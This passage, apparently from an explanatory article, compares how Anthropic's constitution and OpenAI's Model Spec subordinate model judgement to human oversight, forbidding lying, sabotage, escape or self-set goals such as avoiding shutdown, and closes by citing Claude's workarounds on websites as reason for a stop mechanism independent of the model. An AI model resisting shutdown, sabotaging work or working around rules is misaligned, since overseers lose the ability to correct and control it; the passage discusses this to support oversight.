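Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, covers what a model should do when its judgement conflicts with human correction. It generally puts supporting human oversight ahead of the model's broader ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. Claude may object, and may refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without the model knowing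 it. A similar argument supports not reducing human authority as a machine grows more confident.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. They also say that a model may not adopt its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown, or appoint itself an enforcer of morality.

Both companies thus give people the final say, but they reserve the highest authority for themselves. Anthropic bases its authority on its responsibility for Claude under current laws and norms, not on any special wisdom. By the same reasoning, decisions about donor lungs would belong to the body accountable for them, not to the developer of any model it uses.

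Published rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them, as Claude's workarounds on real websites show. People who rely on such rules therefore still need a way to stop the model without its cooperation.
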